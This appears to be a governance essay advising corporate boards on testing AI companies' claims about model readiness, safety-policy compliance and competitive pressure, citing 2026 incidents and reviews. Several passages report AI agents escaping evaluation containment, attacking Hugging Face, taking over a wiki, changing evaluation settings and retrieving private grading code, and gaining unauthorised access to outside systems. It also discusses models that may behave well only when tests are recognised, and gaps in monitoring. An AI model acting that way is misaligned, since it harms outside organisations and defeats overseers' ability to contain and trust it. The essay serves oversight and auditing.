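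The company has since added a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For any other problem, someone must first give the order, so a director should also ask how long that takes. Withdrawing a product is harder than stopping a research job, because customers may have built their businesses on it. A useful drill would establish who can switch the model off at three in the morning and what those customers would use instead.

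The claim that a model is ready to release depends on the company noticing problems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. METR's account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), adds that when the test began, nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier models' research work.

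A search that finds nothing has the same weakness as other clean results. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million records, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

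Finding the four known cases again is some evidence that the wider search worked. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like. Planting a few dozen invented incidents would measure the detection rate much better. The searchers would need to repeat the measurement for each new model, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

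### Anthropic's low-risk claim and METR's review

In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed claim of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

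Anthropic's argument has eight claims, beginning with the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Other claims concern monitoring and controls, which Anthropic considers likely to limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from this severe, undetected kind. In that worst case, the argument relies heavily on such a model not existing.

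Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that it doesn't: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training that these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Taken alone, none supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test could distort both the assessment and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

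METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced for evaluators that month, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

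METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report had disclosed some lapses, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

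An executive could truthfully tell the board that METR agreed with the company and still leave the directors with the wrong idea. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion holds only until a more capable model arrives. Alignment and good safeguards might carry over to the next model, but METR was least persuaded by those parts of the case. Its doubt about the methods is also serious, because a report that would probably have reached the same conclusion at a higher level of risk does not test the claim, however long and candid it is.

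In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. The staff survey that Anthropic cited was small, and the summary of it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own evaluations. Directors who had only management's paper would have reached the right conclusion without adequate grounds for it.

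### Readiness before release

Anthropic's report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that the company does not plan to release. Companies increasingly have to claim that a model is ready for training, testing or use by their own staff long before customers see it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a board that looked only at releases would never have received a readiness claim about it. Running the evaluation still depended on a readiness claim, which was that the test environment would contain the agents.

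There were already reasons for doubt. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. Moody (2026) writes in Techdirt that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public around the start of September. On July 4, an internal service that the agents were misusing became unstable and went down. Staff began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞.

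From that point, any decision to continue or resume the evaluations amounted to a new claim that the environment was safe. The company had a warning on record, whether or not it had reached the person making the decision. Two weeks later, OpenAI still had not contained its agents. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes the company's statement that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

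A director who asked in early July whether the environment was secure would probably have been told how the controls were designed to work. It would have been more useful to ask whether anything had happened since the last check that nobody could yet explain. From July 4, the correct answer to that question was yes. The director could then have asked who had to confirm the cause before the next run began. The engineers who see an outage, the security staff who investigate it and the researchers waiting for results may be different people, and each group can reasonably assume that another has dealt with the problem.

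This is easy to say in hindsight. Services fail all the time, and a company that stopped work after every failure would get little done. The rule makes sense only when the unexplained failure is inside the system that contains a model with strong hacking skills.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company intends to release the model. OpenAI therefore had to show that it was ready to continue training Astra, and it paused some of that work.

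In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions about development and internal use. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

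OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves to the next. The readiness claim differs at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What "ready" has to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring | The environment would hold a model that tried to leave |
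| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The model can be trusted with much of an employee's access |
| Release | The public, including people who want to misuse it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | The safeguards survive determined users at large scale |

A board should look most closely at the move from the first stage to the second. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but alignment is one of the main protections once the model leaves the sealed environment. The company tests alignment before that step and keeps its classifiers and monitors in place. Directors should still ask which test result justified the extra trust, and whether a misaligned model could have produced the same result.

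Formal coverage is also thinnest for internal deployment. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. Outsiders can examine internal use if companies let them. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

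Some researchers doubt that safety cases are the right thing to ask for yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish it, so that other scientists can judge it. This is a strong reason not to treat a finished safety case as proof, but a weaker reason not to ask for one, because writing down the argument shows directors which statements are too vague to test. A board that reads "the model is unlikely to resist oversight" can send the safety case back and ask which behaviour, in which test, would have changed that conclusion.

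### What directors must know themselves

Testing a readiness claim requires knowledge of evaluation design, security, statistics and the field in which the harm would occur. No director will be an expert in all of these, but a board can hire experts in most of them.

The board should hire security experts rather than rely on a director for this skill. Staying good at breaking into systems takes constant practice, and a director who did it ten years ago may be overconfident. The board, or one of its committees, should choose the team that attacks the system and receive its report directly, because a team that hopes management will hire it again has a reason to hold back.

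The board also has to bring in subject experts from outside, because different dangers require different expertise. Only someone who has worked with pathogens can tell whether the answers that got past a filter contain the difficult step or just repeat a textbook. For attacks on a power grid, the board would need a grid engineer. The board can learn little from a list of failures until such an expert has sorted them by how much each would help an attacker.

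A specialist should handle the harder statistics, such as trials that are not independent, but every director who votes on a release should know the rule of three and ask how many trials a clean result represents. Directors from banking or insurance may find this the easiest part, since their industries have long had to plan for rare, very large losses.

At least one director must understand evaluation design well enough to judge whether a test would have come out differently if the model were not ready. The board can't rely entirely on outside experts for this, because it needs some of the same judgement to choose them, write their instructions and notice when they have answered an easier question than the one it asked. The OpenAI Foundation has two directors with a technical background in AI, Kolter and Christiano, although neither can vote on the PBC's board.

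Directors cannot hire anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable. A security team can report that four skilled people tried for two weeks to break the safeguards and failed. The directors have to decide whether that result is enough for a model that millions of people will use, preferably before testing begins.

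## The claim that the safety policy was followed

A model can be harmless or dangerous whether or not the company followed its own safety policy, so whether it followed the policy is a separate question from whether the model was ready. It is also easier to test, because the company usually has dated records of what it did.

### Five statements in one

An executive who tells the board "we followed our safety framework" is making at least five statements:

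- A written policy was in force on the day of the decision.
- The policy covered this decision.
- Staff carried out every step that it required.
- They finished those steps before the decision.
- The policy was good enough.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Records can settle all of them except whether the policy was good enough.

The board can establish what the policy was from a dated copy. It also needs a record of who decided that the policy applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, important agents that only its staff use, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, decides. To check which steps were completed, the board can use the reports they produce. OpenAI's staff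 write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections it needs, and the company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. The board can compare the timestamps on these documents with the launch time to establish the order of events.

No record can establish that the policy was good enough, because that depends on what the policy leaves out. The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did far less damage. A company could follow every rule it wrote for catastrophes and still need a better rule for incidents like this one.

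Directors are most likely to take for granted that a safety measure covers everything it should. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems its staff use. After the break-in, it acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by members of two advocacy groups, points out. If a director had asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its agents, management could have honestly said yes.

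### Three features and one approval

The best-documented false claim about a safety process comes from OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed models before release. In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

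Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the same episode in the New Yorker in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that, in their account, Toner asked for the documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on insiders, probably including some of the same people, so they are closer to one well-supported account than to two independent ones. Nobody has published the DSB's own papers.

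Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman had not told the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists this as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire him in November 2023. Toner's request for documents could not have uncovered the India test, because she was checking something Altman had said, and he had not mentioned India. To find it, a director would have needed a list of everywhere the model was in use.

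The board had the same difficulty with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Elon Musk's companies, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

In 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. In a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, she said that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered "No", TechYes (2026) reports. According to ForkLog's summary of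 the New Yorker's investigation, Kwon did not understand where Altman had got the idea.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that Murati made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested to an expert witness that Altman had released it without a safety review. Molo's suggestion is not evidence, and AI Directory's short summary of a deposition is not much better. The DSB's file on GPT-4 Turbo would show whether the review took place.

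The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. According to Piedmont Exedra, he answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Molo still had to prove. His point is still sound, because when a company skips a review and nothing goes wrong, the board learns something about that model but gets no reassurance about the next review.

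### Altman's answer and the end of the trial

This testimony came out because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman and its president Greg Brockman for betraying its charitable purpose. Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that Altman blamed "misunderstandings" on the stand and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". Molo listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Murati, Toner, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the former director Tasha McCauley. Altman said he disagreed with them. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

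OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. That is a fair reason to discount Musk's account, but a weaker reason to discount Murati's. Although she now runs a rival AI company, she called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

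OpenAI has also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board commissioned after Altman's return. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published this summary but not the evidence. The review was about Altman's removal, and a reader cannot tell from it how many of the three features the DSB had approved.

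The trial did not settle this either. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on May 18 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury never reached the merits of his complaint, so the verdict is not evidence for or against what the witnesses said about the DSB.

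### Ask for the record, then ask the approver

Toner and Murati each checked one of Altman's statements with very little effort. If the statements had been true, Toner would probably have found three approvals in the file, and Kwon would probably have told Murati that his department had exempted the model.

A board can routinely test this claim by asking for the record of the approval and then speaking to the person who supposedly gave it. It makes sense to get the record first, so that the board has the details before its questions can influence anyone's memory. But some decisions are never written down. If a lawyer decides over the phone that a model needs no review, there may be nothing in the file. The board then can't tell from the file whether the lawyer said it, and can only find out by asking the lawyer.

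The director should ask the approver "What did you decide, and about which version?" because it is harder to answer without remembering the decision than "Did you approve this?", which invites a busy person to agree with the chief executive. The director should also speak to the approver without the executive in the room. Murati complained that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and a director can discover that only by comparing what each person heard.

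A board can make these checks without judging anyone's motives. Altman may have intended to mislead the directors, or he may have remembered one approval as three. Either way, they had wrong information about two features of a powerful model and could have corrected it that week.

Directors also need to know what "approved" means under the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The *Preparedness Framework* allows leadership to decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, but only if it reviews it. An executive could therefore truthfully report that OpenAI had approved a release under the framework even if the advisory group had recommended against it or had never met. Directors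 should ask what the group recommended.

Finding a false claim is only useful if the board acts on it. Toner made her discovery most of a year before the board fired Altman. When the directors fired him, they were reluctant to explain why. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told them that the executive team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board gave way. A dated list of Altman's statements, each next to the record that contradicted it, might have helped the directors defend their decision, though it may not have changed many minds by then. It would have been more useful in early 2023, when the board could have put the discrepancy in its minutes, asked Altman to correct it, and required the DSB's papers with every later request.

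Directors who had doubted particular statements by the CEO came to doubt the CEO generally. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. A part-time board in that position would have to check everything the CEO told it, which it can't do.

### When people read the same rule differently

Toner's check worked because whether the DSB had approved a feature was a question with a yes-or-no answer. A record is less decisive when the two sides disagree about what the policy required.

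In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that the framework required, and so had broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

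The *Preparedness Framework* sets out its rules in a table. For models with High cyber capability, the requirements column includes safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not limit them to autonomous models. The wording about autonomy is in the neighbouring column, which explains that a model able to act alone for a long time and get past OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk. Read literally, the requirement has no exception, so the text favours the critics, though the neighbouring column gives some support to OpenAI's account of what it intended.

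A director could make progress without deciding who is right. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to satisfy the requirement, including showing through evaluations of long-range autonomy that the model cannot act on its own. On either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The board could ask for the evaluation and its date. It could also ask when staff began using the model on a large scale, since the table ties the requirement to internal use rather than to release.

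An interpretation also deserves much less weight if it first appears when a model is about to break the rule. OpenAI's position would be strong if the advisory group had written down in 2025 that the rule applied only to autonomous models. As with release standards, it is cleaner to amend the rule before making the decision that depends on it.

### A rule with a blank in it

At the higher danger level, "Critical", the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not contain such a standard. OpenAI had no model at that level when it wrote the rule, and said it expected to update the framework before it had one.

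Astra reached that point first, which led to the partial pause of August 2026. Not For Private Gain objected in September that OpenAI had since designated Astra as Critical and restarted its largest training run, on August 28, without updating the framework. OpenAI had announced protections such as isolated test environments, extra encryption for the model's weights and more monitoring. The critics said the company had improvised these only when it needed them, but gave it some credit for slowing down and promising an update.

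Whether OpenAI followed its policy depends on how strictly one reads the wording. OpenAI had said only that it *expected* to update the framework in time, which is weaker than a promise. The rule also doesn't state where OpenAI must specify the safeguards, so a generous reader could accept the August announcement and conclude that development could continue. A strict reader would answer that "halt" means stopping all of Astra's development, so pausing some of it was not enough, and that a list of protections is not a standard until someone specifies how good they must be.

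Four dates would narrow the disagreement: when staff first had evidence that Astra might be Critical, when the company formally decided that it was, when someone wrote down which safeguards would be adequate, and when each part of the work stopped and restarted. If large-scale training continued between the formal decision and the written standard, it would be hard to call that compliance, even on a generous reading.

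Directors could have dealt with this much earlier, because anyone who read the framework in April 2025 could see that the Critical standard was missing. The statement that a policy existed was only partly true for this level of danger. The board could have tied management's deadline to the work, for instance by requiring the Critical standard to exist before OpenAI begins any training run that might produce a Critical model.

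The framework also commits OpenAI to review it at least once a year. The critics note that by September the framework was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's restructuring. That looks bad, but it does not prove that nobody reviewed the framework, because OpenAI promised only to review and "potentially" update it. A dated note of the review would establish whether it took place.

### Two frameworks at one company

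Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two policies differ in ways that matter for checking compliance, though OpenAI presents them as complementary and says it will keep using the older one, including where its own practices go beyond the law.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
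|---|---|---|
| Models used only by staff | Covers agents that are a substantial advance, and any model at the Critical level | Covers some, for risks from evading oversight |
| A model that can attack many hardened systems without human help | OpenAI halts development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Top risk tier, with no automatic halt |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI will arrange it where it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
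| Changes to the policy | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal team oversees changes and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee |

The most striking difference is in the second row. The two documents define the top level of hacking ability in almost identical words, but the older policy requires a halt when a model reaches it, while under the newer one the response depends on whether OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable.

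Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. There is a reasonable case for having both, since a company that faces penalties for breaking its promises will want to separate what it must do from what it hopes to do, and may otherwise stop making ambitious promises. But after a decision that broke the older framework, an executive can now say "we complied with our framework" and mean the newer one. Directors should ask which document and which version the executive means. OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material change to publish it with the reasons, so the text on its website on launch day may not be the version that was in force.

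The newer framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This record is especially useful because a board can ask for the list of conditions at release and go back to it six months later.

### Safeguards that fail after approval

Anthropic disclosed two lapses in its August 2026 Risk Report: the eleven-month gap in a classifier and the agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions. A director could have read a sound monitoring policy and a full set of approvals without learning of either lapse.

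A dated report is enough to show that a one-time step, such as an evaluation, took place. But a safeguard has to work every day, so the board needs records that the safeguard itself produces, such as a weekly count of the requests it blocked. If a filter normally blocks several hundred requests a week and the count drops to zero, either the attackers have stopped trying or the filter is off.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these lapses, and a board should be careful not to punish the managers who find them. Any company that makes hundreds of safety decisions a year will get some wrong. If management reports no lapses, directors should suspect that nobody is looking for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to track and investigate reported cases of noncompliance, so its directors can ask to see the log and how many entries came from staff complaints or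 from the company's own checks.

### How to audit a year of decisions

Checking one claim at a time, as Toner did, works when a director already has a reason to ask. To find out whether the company generally follows its policy, the board needs an audit, which should cover a fixed period, such as a year.

The auditor starts with a list of every decision the policy might have applied to: releases, large training runs, internal deployments, major changes to existing models, and exceptions. The list should include decisions to continue an activity. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Both were safety decisions, although neither involved a product launch.

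This list matters more than anything that follows. If the safety team compiles it from its own files, it will contain only decisions that reached the team, all of which will have a file. The India test would not have appeared on such a list. The auditor should instead build the list from records kept for other purposes, such as server logs of which model versions answered requests, bills for computing power and contracts with partners. Any model that appears in those records but not in the safety team's files is an audit finding.

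Next, the auditor chooses which decisions to examine. These should include every exception and every release of a model at a high danger level. A random sample of the other decisions is enough, provided that management doesn't choose it or know in advance what is in it.

Suppose a company made 40 decisions in a year and skipped a required step in four of them, and an auditor checks a random sample of ten. The chance that the first decision sampled is sound is 36 in 40, the chance that the second is also sound is 35 in 39, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 30% chance that all ten are sound, so the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four.

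| Decisions out of 40 with a skipped step | Chance that a sample of 10 includes one | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | Over 99% |

A small sample will probably expose a company that often ignores its policy, but it can easily miss a single lapse. If an auditor checks ten of 40 decisions and finds that all ten followed the policy, the auditor still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that nine of the 40 skipped a step. Since a single lapse could matter, a company with only 40 decisions might as well have all of them examined. Sampling makes more sense when there are hundreds.

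For each decision, the auditor writes down what the policy required on that date and then collects the timestamps, preferably those recorded automatically by systems rather than dates typed into a form. Four invented releases illustrate what the auditor might find.

| Release | Evaluation finished | Approval | Launch | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 3 | March 5 | March 9 | In order |
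| B | May 12 | May 10 | May 14 | Approved before the results existed |
| C | June 20 | June 24 | June 21 | Launched three days before approval |
| D | No record | August 2 | August 4 | Evaluation skipped, or its record lost |

The problem with release B is the easiest to miss. The company completed every step before the launch, so the release would pass a checklist, but whoever approved it could not have read the final results. For release D, the auditor should find out whether the evaluation took place before calling the release a breach. If the policy requires documentation, as OpenAI's does, the lost record is a separate, smaller breach. The auditor should then interview a few randomly chosen approvers about what they decided.

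The auditor should examine exceptions to the policy separately. Some are legitimate, and the *Preparedness Framework* provides for several, including a fast track for urgent risks and a clause on rivals' releases. For each exception, the auditor should record who asked for it, who granted it, the reason given and whether it expired. If the executive who wanted the launch also signed the waiver, nobody independent has reviewed it. If the company has waived the same step six times in a year, it has in effect dropped that step from the policy, and should either say so or resume the step.

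A company can also avoid a breach by changing the rule. The auditor should compare every version of the policy from the period and look for requirements that the company weakened shortly before a decision that would have breached them. For example, when OpenAI revised the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it gave lower priority to safety drills and removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI published both changes and its reasons, including that it preferred continuous testing to occasional drills. That preference may well be right, but a director who remembers the earlier promise should know that it no longer binds the company.

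The auditor should also look at the decisions that went against management. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said there had been no pushback. These delays are better evidence that the committee matters than any number of approvals, because a committee that existed for show would be unlikely to delay anything. The files on those cases should show what the committee asked for and whether it got an answer before the release.

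A sensible objection is that audits reward paperwork. If staff know that somebody will check for a completed report before each launch, they will complete one, perhaps by shortening the evaluation. The company's record would improve while its safety got worse. An auditor can limit this by choosing one or two evaluations each year and having somebody rerun them. This takes longer than reading files, but staff can't pass the check just by filling in a form.

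### Who can do the audit

The work calls for audit skill and legal skill in roughly equal parts. An experienced auditor knows how to test whether a list is complete and how much a sample proves, and is used to asking for documents that people are reluctant to produce. A lawyer is better able to judge what "halt further development" obliged the company to do, or which of two frameworks has the force of law. Many boards already have directors who have chaired audit committees or run regulated businesses, and this work should be familiar to them. A later section covers the problems with choosing outside auditors.

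Neither skill is enough to recognise an inadequate test. The *Preparedness Framework* requires evaluations to come close to the most a capable attacker could get out of a model. Testers should use the model's strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses a task on safety grounds. If they use the ordinary version instead and it refuses 60% of the tasks, it cannot score above 40%, however dangerous it would be without the refusals. The file would contain a finished evaluation, a low score and an approval, all dated in the right order, and an auditor without technical knowledge would pass it.

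Such mistakes make the sample much less useful. In the earlier example, if the auditor recognises only half of the skipped or inadequate steps in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls from 70% to 42%. The audit team therefore needs someone who has designed or run evaluations of this kind and had no part in the ones under review. That person should read the raw results as well as the report, starting with how often the model refused.

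## The claim that competitors leave no time for delay

Directors can check the company's own records to see whether it followed its safety policy. They have no such records for competitors, so when an executive says "if we wait a month, we lose", directors often have little basis for judging the claim except their opinion of the executive.

The argument behind that sentence has four premises:

- A rival will soon release something comparable.
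- Coming later would cost the company something large.
- The delay would not reduce harm enough to justify that cost.
- No agreement or rule could slow everyone down together.

The executive's argument depends on all four premises. A director who thinks each is 80% likely, and that they are independent, should be only 41% confident that all four hold. The real figure would be a little higher because some of the premises are linked. For instance, a rival that is close behind is also more likely to take customers.

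### How close the rivals are

The most quoted figures for 2026 come from Dario Amodei, a chief executive, who wrote on November 30 that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

These figures are plausible, but they are also a management claim. Amodei gave them to show that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice by delaying its next model, and the sacrifice looks larger if the lead is small. An executive who wants to launch early also has a reason to describe the lead as small.

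People can misjudge a race for years. In the late 1950s many American officials thought the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles. Analysts had seen few actual Soviet missiles, so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. Satellite photographs of the launch sites later showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could hit the United States, down from their June estimate of 50 to 100.

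An executive who counts a rival's chips and researchers and concludes that it will launch next month is making an estimate. The board should ask whether anyone has seen direct evidence that the rival is about to launch.

### Measuring a lead

The simplest way to measure the company's lead over a rival is to compare the dates when their models first reached the same score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. If the company's model first scored 70% on March 1 and the rival's did so on June 15, the company was three and a half months ahead. One benchmark can mislead, so directors should ask for the same comparison on several benchmarks where neither model is close to the maximum score, with both models using the same tools and settings.

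A lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old rate, a rival three months behind has about twice as much progress to make up as before.

Benchmarks also don't cover models that companies keep internal, such as Anthropic's "Model 2" and the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A company can therefore trail its competitors in released models but lead them in research, or the reverse.

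Release histories are better for predicting launches. Staff can list every major release from the past two years and how long the next company took to match each one. If the median is ten weeks, an executive who expects a rival to catch up in two weeks should have specific evidence, such as a customer who has already tried the rival's new model.

Directors need data on customers who switched to learn what happens when the company falls behind. Staff should find the periods when a rival had the better model, count the customers who left, subtract the number who would normally leave in that time, and check how many came back within six months. It helps to count large businesses and individual subscribers separately, since they may behave very differently.

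The board can also score management's earlier forecasts. Suppose an executive said on ten occasions that there was a 90% chance of a rival launching within a month, and a rival did so four times. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a launch as 1 and no launch as 0. The executive's score is (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) ÷ 10, or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who had said 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Ten forecasts are a small sample, and few boards have even that many, but a board with this record should treat the executive's next "90%" as closer to 40%.

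### What a late release costs

"We would fall behind" can mean that the company would lose sales, its technical lead or its influence over how the industry handles safety. Executives often switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

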